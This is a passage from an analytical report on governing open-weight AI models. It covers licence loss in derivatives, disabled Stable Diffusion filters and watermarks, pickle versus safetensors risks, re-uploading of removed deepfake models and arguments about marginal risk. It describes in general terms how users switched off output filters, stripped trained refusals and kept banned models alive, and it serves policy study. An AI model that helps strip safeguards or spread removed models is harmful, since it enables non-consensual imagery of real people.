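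When makers of Gemma derivatives change the licence, they most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, both permissive. Google's terms forbid using the model for pornography, while Apache 2.0 and MIT have no such rule. Google also requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of its terms, so a maker who only changes the licence label may be breaking them.

The direction of change is not very surprising. Nobody who fine-tunes an Apache-licensed model has a reason to put Google's licence on it, so changes involving Google's licence almost have to be away from it. The 15% does not measure how often restrictive licences in particular get lost, because more than 60% of the licences that uploaders report are Apache or MIT. The Trainer, a tool in Hugging Face's Transformers library, helps preserve licence labels by copying the parent's licence tag to the fine-tuned model unless the user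 chooses another.

Model cards, the files that describe models, get shorter from parent to child. Where both models have a card, the parent's is about twice as long on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. Some of this shortening is harmless, since a child's card can refer readers to the parent's. The comparison also counts a parent once for each child, so the long cards of a few famous base models heavily affect the average.

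About 30% of derivatives have cards marked as automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues found this wording in fine-tunes and adapters but not in merges or quantised copies, which suggests that it comes from training tools. One likely source is the Trainer's template, which fills in the training settings and software versions but writes "More information needed" under the headings for training data and for intended uses and limitations. A hidden comment asks users to check and complete the card and then delete the comment, but many evidently publish the card unchanged. The tool has therefore spread the documentation it can fill in automatically, while the sections most important for safety remain empty.

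### Licences that restrict use

Most licences that restrict use follow one of a few patterns. Stable Diffusion's first licence belongs to the OpenRAIL family, short for Open Responsible AI Licences. It lets anyone use, change and sell the model, but forbids certain uses, including harassment, harming minors and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include the licence and impose the same restrictions on the recipient. Under the licence, derivatives include models distilled from Stable Diffusion's outputs.

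Meta's Llama licences likewise require people who distribute a derivative to include the licence and follow Meta's list of forbidden uses. Since Llama 3, the derivative's name must also begin with "Llama". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the best-known Llama derivatives, begins with "DeepSeek" instead. Its Hugging Face page lists its licence as MIT, although the model card mentions that the base model was released under Meta's licence.

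If the maker of just one derivative labels it Apache and omits the base model's license restrictions, someone who builds on that derivative may never see them. The maker can't legally grant rights that the base model's developer withheld, but the next person has no reason to suspect a problem.

The original developer could sue, but Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found no case in which a developer had asked a court for damages or an order to stop. They doubt that such a case would succeed. Such a licence relies on copyright, and weights may not be copyrightable because they are produced by computation and are purely functional. A contract might still bind the person who accepted it, but not a third party who got the files or outputs from somebody else.

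Stable Diffusion would have been an obvious test of whether developers enforce their licences. Its licence forbids the uses involved in making non-consensual intimate imagery, but many people have used the model to make it anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, went to court over websites that used modified open models for this purpose.

Legislators have begun to rely on licence terms to keep safety features in place. A 2024 California law requires AI providers to make their systems mark what they generate, and to require licensees to keep this function working. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revoking the licence doesn't remove a copy of the model that has already been downloaded. Henderson and Lemley would prefer laws that forbid harmful uses directly.

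### From models to applications

Restrictions become even harder to find once someone builds a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for programs that mention any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the code to confirm that it loaded the model, and compared the model's licence with the licences in the application's files.

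In 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application, the application broke the model's licence terms, according to the study's rules. In 85% of these cases, the model had a licence written for AI, usually with restrictions on use, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the applications that used models with AI licences kept a licence of that type.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used to judge licence compatibility. It falls to 3.2% with the European Union's table of compatible licences and to 1.1% with a table from earlier research. Those tables largely omit the special terms of AI licences, so they probably miss real violations. But Jewitt and colleagues' rules may be too strict. Many applications contain only a model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs them. Their developers don't distribute the model itself, so the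 duty to pass on its terms may not apply. Even so, people who check only the application's licence will rarely learn that the model it uses has restrictions.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It found that AI licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, and declared a licence, 314 dropped StarCoder's. Permissive licences survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time, but this is weak evidence that anyone passed them on. In the 2025 study, 91% of application licences were permissive, so most permissive models would end up in permissively licensed applications even if nobody looked at the model's terms.

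Copyleft licences, which let people modify and distribute a work only if they share the result on the same terms, are more informative. They survived in 39.0% of steps from model to application, although only about 6% of application licences in the 2025 study were copyleft. They survived in just 0.9% of steps from dataset to model. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools for checking copyleft terms for decades, while no comparable tool tracks a licence from a dataset to an application. Some of the 39.0% may also come from programmers who already prefer copyleft and pick models to match.

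Even permissive licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) audited permissively licensed projects for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* and found both the text and a notice in 74.2% of applications on GitHub but only 3.2% of models on Hugging Face. Programmers have a longer tradition of licensing their work, but the two sites also handle licences differently. If someone picks a licence while creating a project on GitHub, the site adds the full text as a file, whereas Hugging Face only stores a label.

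GitHub doesn't copy other people's notices, and when a model came with a proper notice, only 5.75% of the applications there that used it kept the notice. Largely the same programmers mostly complied where the site copied the notice for them. Since the legal duty is also small, this is the clearest support for the original prediction.

### Fewer people download models with known training data

Disclosure of training data has declined as well. For their study of downloads, Longpre and colleagues had trained annotators check what the developers of 2,875 popular models had published. The table gives each group's share of downloads, in per cent:

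| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8 | 23.4 | 31.6 | 43.1 |
| No documented licence | 17.3 | 29.5 | 27.7 | 31.2 |

Someone who downloads a popular model today is much less likely than before to be able to find out what data it was trained on. These figures don't show that individual developers became more secretive, because generative models have also replaced many of the classifiers and embedding models that dominated earlier downloads. Researchers had trained many of those older models on well-known public datasets.

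Only the developer knows what data went into a model, so no tool can disclose it for them. Hugging Face offers a metadata field for naming datasets, but an earlier audit cited in *Don't Trust the Label* found that only 7.1% of models used it.

A developer might still document a model out of self-interest. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%. The median model card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the bottom 80%. Longer cards may attract users, or companies with large staffs may both write longer cards and have more users anyway. The popular cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and code, but naming the training data had at most a negligible association with popularity. So if documentation benefits developers, the benefit probably comes from the parts that help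 people run the model, which need not mention the training data.

### Stable Diffusion's filter and watermark

The script that came with the first version of Stable Diffusion contained two safeguards. One was the output filter. It turned each finished picture into a CLIP vector, u, and compared it with stored vectors c₁ to c₁₇, each of which stood for a forbidden concept. It blocked the picture if, for any of them,

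similarity(u, cᵢ) > tᵢ

where tᵢ is the threshold for that concept. The developers published the vectors but not the concepts. Rando and colleagues worked them out in 2022 and found that all 17 were sexual, so the filter let violent pictures through.

The other safeguard was an invisible watermark that spelled "StableDiffusionV1" in the picture's data, so that software could later recognise the picture as machine-made.

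Neither safeguard was in the weights, so anyone who wrote a different program for running the model had to add them again, and few had a reason to. ComfyUI has neither built in. The most popular early interface, by a programmer known as AUTOMATIC1111, left the filter off unless the user turned it on. Nobody has counted how many people ran the model with the filter on, but a working filter would have made most of the adult models that people built on version 1 useless.

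Hugging Face's Diffusers library, a central tool, turns the filter on by default for version 1.5, but that was not enough to preserve it. The filter took up memory, sometimes blocked harmless pictures, and blocked exactly what some users were trying to make, so many people had reasons to turn it off.

The watermark is a harder case for the prediction because it was invisible and put almost no burden on users. But it helped other people rather than the users themselves: those who came across the picture later, and anyone compiling a dataset who wanted to leave out machine-made images. For Stable Diffusion XL, Diffusers adds a watermark by default only if the user has separately installed a watermarking package, and people who have never heard of the package won't install it.

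### How safetensors became the standard

The same company handled a safer file format differently. Most models for PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, used to come as pickle files. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which the computer carries out when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that deletes the user's files or steals a password as soon as the user opens the model.

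Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. Each file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number format and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights themselves, and nothing in the file is code to execute.

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI then had the security company Trail of Bits examine the safetensors library. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues delivered the results in May 2023 in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the auditors had found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, and that all three organisations planned to make the format their default.

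Hugging Face carried out the plan in stages. It made safetensors a required part of Transformers, so users got it automatically. From version 4.30.0, Transformers loaded the safetensors copy of a model if there was one. From version 4.35.0, it also saved models in that format by default, as Hugging Face announced in *transformers 4.35.0*. The code change, *Safetensors serialization by default*, dates from 31 October 2023.

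Safetensors also had practical benefits that users could notice. According to EleutherAI, the files loaded around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, and a program could read only the part it needed. Some users cared more about speed than about security. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) quotes one who thought speed was the real point of the format.

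Their study also shows that the format would have spread slowly if every developer had needed to act. Hugging Face built a tool that converted existing models and sent the owners a proposed change. Owners accepted 13.9% of these proposals, and 83.5% were still open when Casey and colleagues collected the data in 2024. Some owners had good reason to hesitate, because a few converted files were broken or gave worse results. Others had probably abandoned their models. Hugging Face's own staff accepted 93% of the proposals sent to them. Still, in a sample of 1,032 older repositories, the tool produced 95.7% of the changes that added a safetensors file.

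### Old pickle files remain

Sources disagree on how complete the change to safetensors has been. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default format for distributing models on the company's site. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of models use it. That figure seems implausibly low, since the main library has used the format by default since 2023. It may be based on a metadata label that many uploaders leave out, rather than on the files themselves.

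Pickle is still in use. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of models were available only as pickles, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded, and that downloads of pickle models were still rising. Newer models use it too. *DITTO* (2026) identified about 9,500 pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, of which Hugging Face's scanner had marked 21 as unsafe. Without the total number of model files, this count doesn't show what share of new models use pickle.

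The number of pickle files also overstates the danger. Casey and colleagues found that 98.7% of repositories kept the pickle file after adding a safetensors copy, but current versions of Transformers open the safetensors copy. Some pickle files don't contain weights at all. The Trainer still saves training settings in a small pickle file, which people upload with their models, so shared tools can spread unsafe habits as well as safe ones.

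Since 2022, PyTorch has had an option that blocks arbitrary instructions in a pickle from running. Few people used it because some existing files wouldn't load with it. In January 2025, PyTorch 2.6 turned the option on by default, so everyone who upgraded got the protection unless they switched it off.

### What a default cannot do

Safetensors took almost no effort to adopt, a central tool applied it for users, and it made loading faster. It also protects the computer of the person who decides whether to use it, whereas an output filter, a watermark or a ban on sexual deepfakes mainly protects other people. At best, users gain nothing from those measures, and otherwise they have to give something up for strangers. They can also easily undo a default they dislike.

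People may give up even a practice that protects them when it blocks something they want to do. Some models come with their own program code, which the Transformers library doesn't run unless the user explicitly allows it. Anyone who wants to use such a model has to turn this protection off, so the default can't help the people who most need it. Trained refusals are a similar exception to the original prediction. They are in the weights, so nobody has to add them again, but people who want a more compliant model remove them, and others weaken them by accident.

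Many programmers pass on copyleft terms even though they have to do it themselves. They have tools that warn them about licence conflicts, and courts have enforced open-source licences. Use restrictions for AI models have neither such tools nor court enforcement, which may explain why they spread poorly better than developers' attitudes do.

Filtering the training data also mainly protects outsiders, but it works without cooperation from later developers because derivative models inherit the gaps in what the base model learned. Users can still choose a different base model, as most did when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on filtered data.

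## Hosting platforms and copies: why removal rarely removes a model

A hosting platform can delete a model from its own site, but anyone who already has the file can upload it again. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was back on Hugging Face within nine days of its removal, and thousands of models of real people appeared there after Civitai banned them. But most people get their models from a few platforms and a few groups of repackagers, who therefore have some control over which models are easy to find.

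### From upload to use

Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a few developers publish models through a few platforms. Other people modify the models and upload the results, and applications then use these versions. For example, a developer might publish a language model's weights at 16 bits each. A repackager converts them into a four-bit GGUF file and uploads it at a new address. Someone then adds that file to a registry, a catalogue from which a program fetches models by name. Ollama, a popular program for running language models, has such a registry, so its users only need to type a short name. A programmer then writes an application that requests the model from the registry.

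If the developer now deletes the original, everything after the first step still works, except applications that fetch the file from the deleted address. Their programmers can usually fix this by entering the address of another copy. Deleting the registry entry would probably affect more people, since many users of the application wouldn't know where else to look.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight platforms for image models whose descriptions advertise something that at least one platform prohibits or restricts, mostly sexual content or copyrighted characters. They found 23,947 listings through May 2026, counting every version and copy separately. About 1,100 software projects on GitHub used 216 of these models, although only 15 of the projects were clearly designed for harmful services. Two companies that run models for customers offered 3,930 of the listings, all but two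 of them from one company. That company's customers never download the weights, so it could withdraw a model from all of them at once.

### Why repackagers exist

A developer usually publishes a model in one or two formats, while users have many kinds of hardware and software. The largest models are also too big for ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues found that the average downloaded model had 827 million parameters in 2023 and 20.8 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so most of the increase came from a minority of very large models. Over the same period, quantised models rose from 1.1% to 12.2% of downloads.

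Three groups do much of the repackaging, converting models for LM Studio (a desktop program for language models), the image program ComfyUI, and Apple's MLX software. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute over 22% of downloads to these groups. In their ranking of developers, the share is slightly higher, at 24.4%. Many of these users probably take the version their program offers without choosing a repackager.

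Repackaging preserves whatever models people ask for, though most of it has nothing to do with avoiding rules. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 language models on Hugging Face that someone had stripped of safety training and 8,164 repackaged copies of them. Three accounts were responsible for 52% of the copies.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 leaves Hugging Face and returns

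Runway's page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was in dispute long before Runway removed it. In *Report: Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the page, Hugging Face labelled the rights to the model as potentially disputed between Runway and Stability AI. Hugging Face said it was waiting for a formal legal request, and the model stayed online.

Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION announced its cleaned dataset. The company called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway did not mention abuse imagery, but a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company only days earlier why the model was still public, so outside pressure may have played a part. The removal applied only to Runway's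 own page, and IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) notes that Civitai had been hosting the model too.

The most popular replacement was on Hugging Face by 7 September. It belongs to an account that lists its interest as "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that Runway's address no longer worked, and someone replied that the new repository had "the same content". Another uploader's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* calls its repository a mirror of Runway's.

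The clearest evidence comes from Comfy-Org, the group that repackages models for ComfyUI. It calls its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* repository an "archival re-upload". One file is identical to Runway's and has the same hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. The other contains the same model converted to 16-bit precision, with some information added at the start. Comfy-Org says it keeps the model for technical reasons such as testing, and warns that it is several generations out of date.

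In Longpre and colleagues' ranking of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the main replacement came second with 2.4% of downloads, and Comfy-Org's copy came fifth with 1.1%. Together they had more downloads than the top model, DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%. Hugging Face dates a model from the creation of its repository, so both copies counted as new and the researchers' one-year age limit did not exclude them. Some of the quick turnover in those figures therefore comes from re-uploads of an old model.

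Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for the main replacement in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. Hawkins and colleagues reported more than 3 million monthly downloads for version 1.5 around the start of 2025. Runway's page had been gone for months by then, so those downloads must also have come from a copy.

Version 1.5 came back so easily partly because anyone with a collection of adapters for it still needed the base model. The licence also lets anyone redistribute the weights, and Hugging Face left the main replacement online under the model's own name, despite Thiel's recommendation against distributing such models. The case shows that a developer can't withdraw a popular model by deleting its own page, but not what would have happened if Hugging Face had tried to remove every copy.

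### Civitai bans models of real people

Civitai tried to remove a whole category of models. Hawkins and colleagues had found 34,439 models there with the "Celebrity" tag at the end of 2024. Some depicted people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The models were uploaded by 2,804 users. About half of these users had uploaded only one, while a single user had uploaded 975.

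Civitai's rules at the time prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, but not models that could make them. An uploader could stay within the rules by showing only harmless example pictures. Users could also post paid requests for others to fulfill. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 that asked for depictions of real people. A small group of users posted most of those 323 requests.

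In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws and pressure from payment processors, which handle card payments. Civitai sold a virtual currency that people spent on the site, so losing card payments would have cut off much of its income. This let payment processors put pressure on Civitai that the people depicted in the models could not. But that pressure had limits. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, mention that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew.

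Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models after the change, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which relied on a list compiled by Wagner and Cetinic. This fits the earlier count, since users were adding almost 2,400 such models a month at the end of 2024, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

### The copies on Hugging Face

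Civitai gave uploaders short notice before deleting their models, and volunteers used that time to make copies. The volunteers had started earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change. LAION, by contrast, had taken LAION-5B offline without notice. Notice is fairer to people who need to save legitimate work, but it also helps those who want to preserve what the platform is trying to remove.

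By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. Many had names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity would not find them. People located them through a separate website that linked each deleted model to its copies. The reporter used the same site to look up the hashes of the models that Civitai had deleted. Hugging Face could have checked its own files against a list of these hashes.

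Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the copies still online more than a week after 404 Media's report. Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to the models in its article. Hugging Face removed some of them, and by 24 July it had not banned the most active uploaders. One model that sexualised a teenage likeness of an actress had been online for almost five months, so its upload predated Civitai's ban. Kamachee and colleagues write that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests, but Transformer reports that figure for this model only.

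Hugging Face's rules may have contributed to the delay. They clearly prohibit sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in them that explicitly bans models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues point to a broader rule against content published without the consent of the people it represents, and conclude that all such models probably break it. If so, a moderator only has to recognise that a model depicts a real person who hasn't agreed to it, rather than judge what each model is for.

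### What the 2026 measurements add

Wang and colleagues have the most recent data on what platforms removed and what survived. They found that 40.76% of the listings in their study were copies from another platform. One archive accounted for 8,318 of these, including 997 models that were no longer on Civitai. Those 997 models make up 12% of the archive's listings but only about 4% of all listings in the study. The paper's abstract leaves this distinction unclear.

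Neither percentage is a survival rate, which would require Wang and colleagues to start with everything Civitai deleted and check how much was still available. The 404 Media investigation comes closer because it started from a list of deleted models. At least 50,000 models had been deleted, and the investigation found more than 5,000 copies, roughly a tenth as many. The true survival rate may be higher, since people can also share models privately or on other platforms.

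Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people across all eight platforms. This figure can't be compared with the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues counted to show a decline, because the two studies used different methods. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model with a particular tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for a limited set of keywords. The keyword search could easily have missed a model with a celebrity's name and no other warning sign.

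The archive gained an unusually large number of listings on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the stricter rules drove model makers to the archive. But the archive consists entirely of models from other platforms, so the jump more likely came from bulk copying than from hundreds of people separately deciding to move. New uploads of such models to Civitai hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

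None of these counts measures whether people made fewer deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied two related events. In late April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against non-consensual intimate imagery, and within about a week a large deepfake site closed because a service provider had dropped it. The researchers measured posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025, and used activity in other pornographic sections of those sites to estimate what would have happened without these events.

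Deepfake activity on the three sites stayed at or above the expected level. On one site, it began rising before either event, so the law and the closure can't explain all of the increase. The study period also includes Civitai's ban, but the researchers did not try to isolate its effect. If the ban greatly reduced the number of deepfakes, the reduction did not show up on these sites. Deepfakes may have declined elsewhere, or people may have kept using models they had already downloaded.

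### Tracing a copy to its source

The simplest way to identify a copy is to compare hashes. Two files with the same SHA-256 hash are, for practical purposes, certain to be identical, but comparing hashes can miss copies that have been altered. Comfy-Org's exact copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the same hash as Runway's file, while the converted version has a different hash even though it contains essentially the same model. A platform can catch some of these cases by comparing the weights themselves and allowing for rounding.

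Fine-tuning changes the weights further, so tracing a fine-tuned model takes a different method. Ha, Ding and colleagues, in *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, need only a model's pictures. They give the suspect model and several known base models the same detailed prompts, use another program to extract visual features from the results, and measure how much the distributions of those features differ. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

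JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

where P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A statistical test then decides whether the suspect is close enough to one of the base models to be a fine-tune of it.

Ha and colleagues report high accuracy with seven base models, even with edited pictures or slightly altered weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) report that a similar method for language models found 80% to 90% of the derivatives in the test. Of the models it identified as derivatives, 90% to 95% actually were.

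Matches found at those rates would be less reliable on a large platform, where most models are unrelated to the banned one. Suppose a platform searches a million models for 1,000 derivatives of a banned model, using a tool that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 900 real derivatives and 9,990 unrelated models, so only about 8% of its matches will be correct. The tool could help moderators decide what to examine first, but deleting every match automatically would remove thousands of unrelated models.

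A platform can also tell little about a model's purpose from its ancestry, since a watercolour model and a sexual deepfake model can both come from Stable Diffusion 1.5. To enforce a ban like Civitai's, a platform has to recognise particular adapters, which it can already do with hashes when people upload them unchanged.

### How much a few platforms can do

Removing every copy is difficult even for a careful platform. If it has a 90% chance of finding each of ten copies, and the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Private copies make the real chance lower, so a determined person will probably still get the model.

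Most people are less determined, and removal is more likely to deter them. They have to know that copies exist and where to find them, because the generic names that hide copies from moderators also hide them from casual users. Platforms can also block models before they appear. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for making photorealistic pictures of children, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. The researchers may have missed some models, but the contrast with the tens of thousands of celebrity models suggests that Civitai's enforcement mattered.

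Repackagers have weaker influence. If one of the three large groups declined to convert a model, that group's users would not find the model in the usual place, but someone else could convert it within hours. The groups could do more by including the model's licence and safety information with every conversion, since many users never see the original page.

The archive that Wang and colleagues studied publishes no content rules, but it relied on Hugging Face to store many of its files. The researchers traced 3,820 of these files to only 424 accounts, and 80% of the repositories had a blank description or none at all. They recommend that platforms share the hashes of models they remove. Hugging Face could then use those hashes to delete unchanged copies on its servers, which would break many of the archive's links even if the archive's operators did nothing.

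## Does one developer's caution matter once other models exist?

By the time Civitai banned models of real people, users had downloaded such models millions of times. A developer who releases a carefully filtered base model today has a similar problem, because nobody can recall the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Wan. A sceptic can argue that safeguards on a new release change little, since anyone who dislikes them can use an older model or a rival's. The developer then puts effort into safeguards and loses users to a less careful competitor.

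Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. Kapoor and colleagues accept part of it. They expect people to keep misusing the image models that are already public, however well developers protect future ones.

### Friction and the piracy comparison

Kamachee and colleagues reply that most people who misuse these models are not very determined. Many of those who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, so a few extra steps may stop them. The paper compares this with piracy, citing research in which legal sales rose by 11–14% after search engines removed links to pirated copies, even though pirated films never disappeared from the internet. Safeguards can also prevent accidental harm and keep abuse from seeming normal, and they make it easier to write laws against people who deliberately remove them.

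The piracy comparison is a better argument for action by platforms than for action by developers. Removing a link makes a pirated copy harder to find, but releasing a safer model leaves the unsafe one just as available. Film viewers could also buy the same film legally.

Kamachee and colleagues claim that early releases set norms, citing LAION-5B, which helped train models that people still use. This example is good evidence that a careless release has lasting effects, but not that a careful one would have made other developers careful. OpenAI's safeguards on DALL-E 2, for instance, did not lead Stable Diffusion's developers to add effective ones.

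### A simple sum

Both sides are making claims about quantities, so it helps to write them down. Suppose that people use several models, that model i has a share sᵢ of all use, and that each unit of its use causes harm at a rate hᵢ. Then

total harm = total use × Σ sᵢhᵢ

Start with one unsafe model that everybody uses. A safer one arrives with a harm rate r times as high, and wins a share s of the users. If total use stays the same, harm falls by the fraction

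s × (1 − r)

If a safer model causes harm at a fifth of the old rate (r = 0.2), it cuts total harm by 8% when 10% of users switch to it and by 48% when 60% do. The sceptic is therefore right only if few people use the safer model.

Adoption and the strength of the safeguard count equally in this formula, so a stricter safeguard can prevent less harm if it drives users away. Suppose a mild safeguard prevents 40% of the harm per user and a strict one prevents 80%. The strict one is better only if the model keeps more than half of the users it would have had with the mild one. Stable Diffusion 2 is an extreme case. It had about 1% as many models built on it as version 1, and the share of adult models among them was roughly half as large, which gives a reduction of about half a per cent.

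The formula also implies that caution matters most when a developer has many users. A company whose next model will win 60% of users whatever it does can prevent a great deal of harm with a safeguard that users hardly notice. An obscure developer can't prevent nearly as much, so it has more reason to accept the sceptic's conclusion that its caution makes little difference.

The sum doesn't account for who switches or for new users. The people who switch may not be the ones who cause harm. Suppose that the safer model cuts harm per user to a fifth of the old rate, and that one user in ten causes all the harm. If 60% of the harmless users switch but only 10% of the harmful ones do, the safer model has 55% of users, yet total harm falls by only 8%. A good new model may also attract people who used nothing before. If it wins 10% of existing users and brings in new users equal to half the original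 number, total harm rises by 2%, even at a fifth of the old rate per user.

The harm rate also has to include harm from derivatives, since people can fine-tune a safe base model into an unsafe one. No one has measured these rates for any real model, so the sum is useful for testing an argument but not for forecasting an outcome.

One developer's caution can matter more over time, because people move on from older models. The leading text model has changed every year or two, and an unsafe model loses share as people switch, even if its weights stay online. Image models have turned over more slowly, but people who make deepfakes moved to FLUX when it came out. An old unsafe model therefore becomes a weaker excuse for a lack of caution each year, provided that newer models are safer. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests of image models, the newer ones were not safer.

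### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues approach the same question from the other direction. They ask how much risk an open model adds to what already exists, such as closed models, web search or older software. They call this the marginal risk, and they think any estimate of it needs six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
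3. Establish what already protects people against it.
4. Show what open models add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still be right, but they don't show by themselves that open models increase the danger.

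Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases. The first was software that searches for security holes. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had such tools and defenders can use them to find and repair the same holes. As of February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues also knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. Their judgement is now dated, because it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't change the balance between attackers and defenders.

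The second case was non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). People had made it with Photoshop for years, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models let someone without any skill make pictures of a chosen person, and many of them run on a laptop or a phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. They thought it was infeasible to stop general image models from spreading, but feasible and justified to act against the distribution of models made specially for NCII.

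Developers can misuse the framework by always taking today's situation as the baseline. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that raises harm by 5% from its current level. Each can truthfully call the marginal risk small, yet together they raise harm by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63). Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, such as offering the same model only through a controlled service, which is a more useful comparison for a developer still deciding what to do. They also acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and won't make developers and platforms coordinate.

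### The case for openness

A developer could avoid all these problems by keeping the weights private, so the benefits of publishing them matter too. Kapoor and colleagues list several. Open weights let more people, not just one company, decide how a model should behave. Hospitals and banks can adapt a model without sending confidential data to anyone. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later, which is often impossible with closed models because companies retire them. Some research also needs a model without safeguards, such as a project that simulated how people behave on social media, including abusive behavior.

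In July 2026 much of the industry made a similar case in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories and read the letter as an attempt to prevent US limits on open models. Fortune (2026) also describes it as a response to a possible ban. Hugging Face, Runway, Black Forest Labs, Ollama and Unsloth signed. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

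The signatories make three main points. Open weights create competition among model developers, chip makers, cloud companies and applications. Outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, whereas a closed one can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Customers who hold the weights don't depend on a single supplier.

The third point follows from the same fact that troubles the sceptic, so it is stronger than it may look. Xu and colleagues note that Meta published Llama weights until 2025, then launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the weights. Anyone who had built a product on Llama could keep using it. But holding the weights doesn't remove every form of dependence, since a company's experience with one model may be of little use with another. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) also reports critics' view that large companies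 use openness to strengthen their own position.

The letter concedes that developers can't control model weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. That is reasonable for computer security, where both sides can use the same tool. It doesn't work for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which the letter never mentions, because having the model that made a sexual deepfake doesn't protect the woman whose face appears in it.

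The case for openness also does not count against most safeguards. A model trained without pornography can be just as open as one trained with it, and it allows the same competition and scrutiny. Kamachee and colleagues regard powerful open models as probably inevitable and argue for making them safer rather than banning them.

### Where to intervene

Filtering the training data has the strongest evidence, which includes the finding in *Deep Ignorance* that its effects on specialised knowledge resist retraining. Bengio and colleagues also rate filtering as more robust than the alternatives, but point out that nobody can be sure of catching everything in a very large dataset and that some dangerous abilities, such as writing code, are ones customers pay for.

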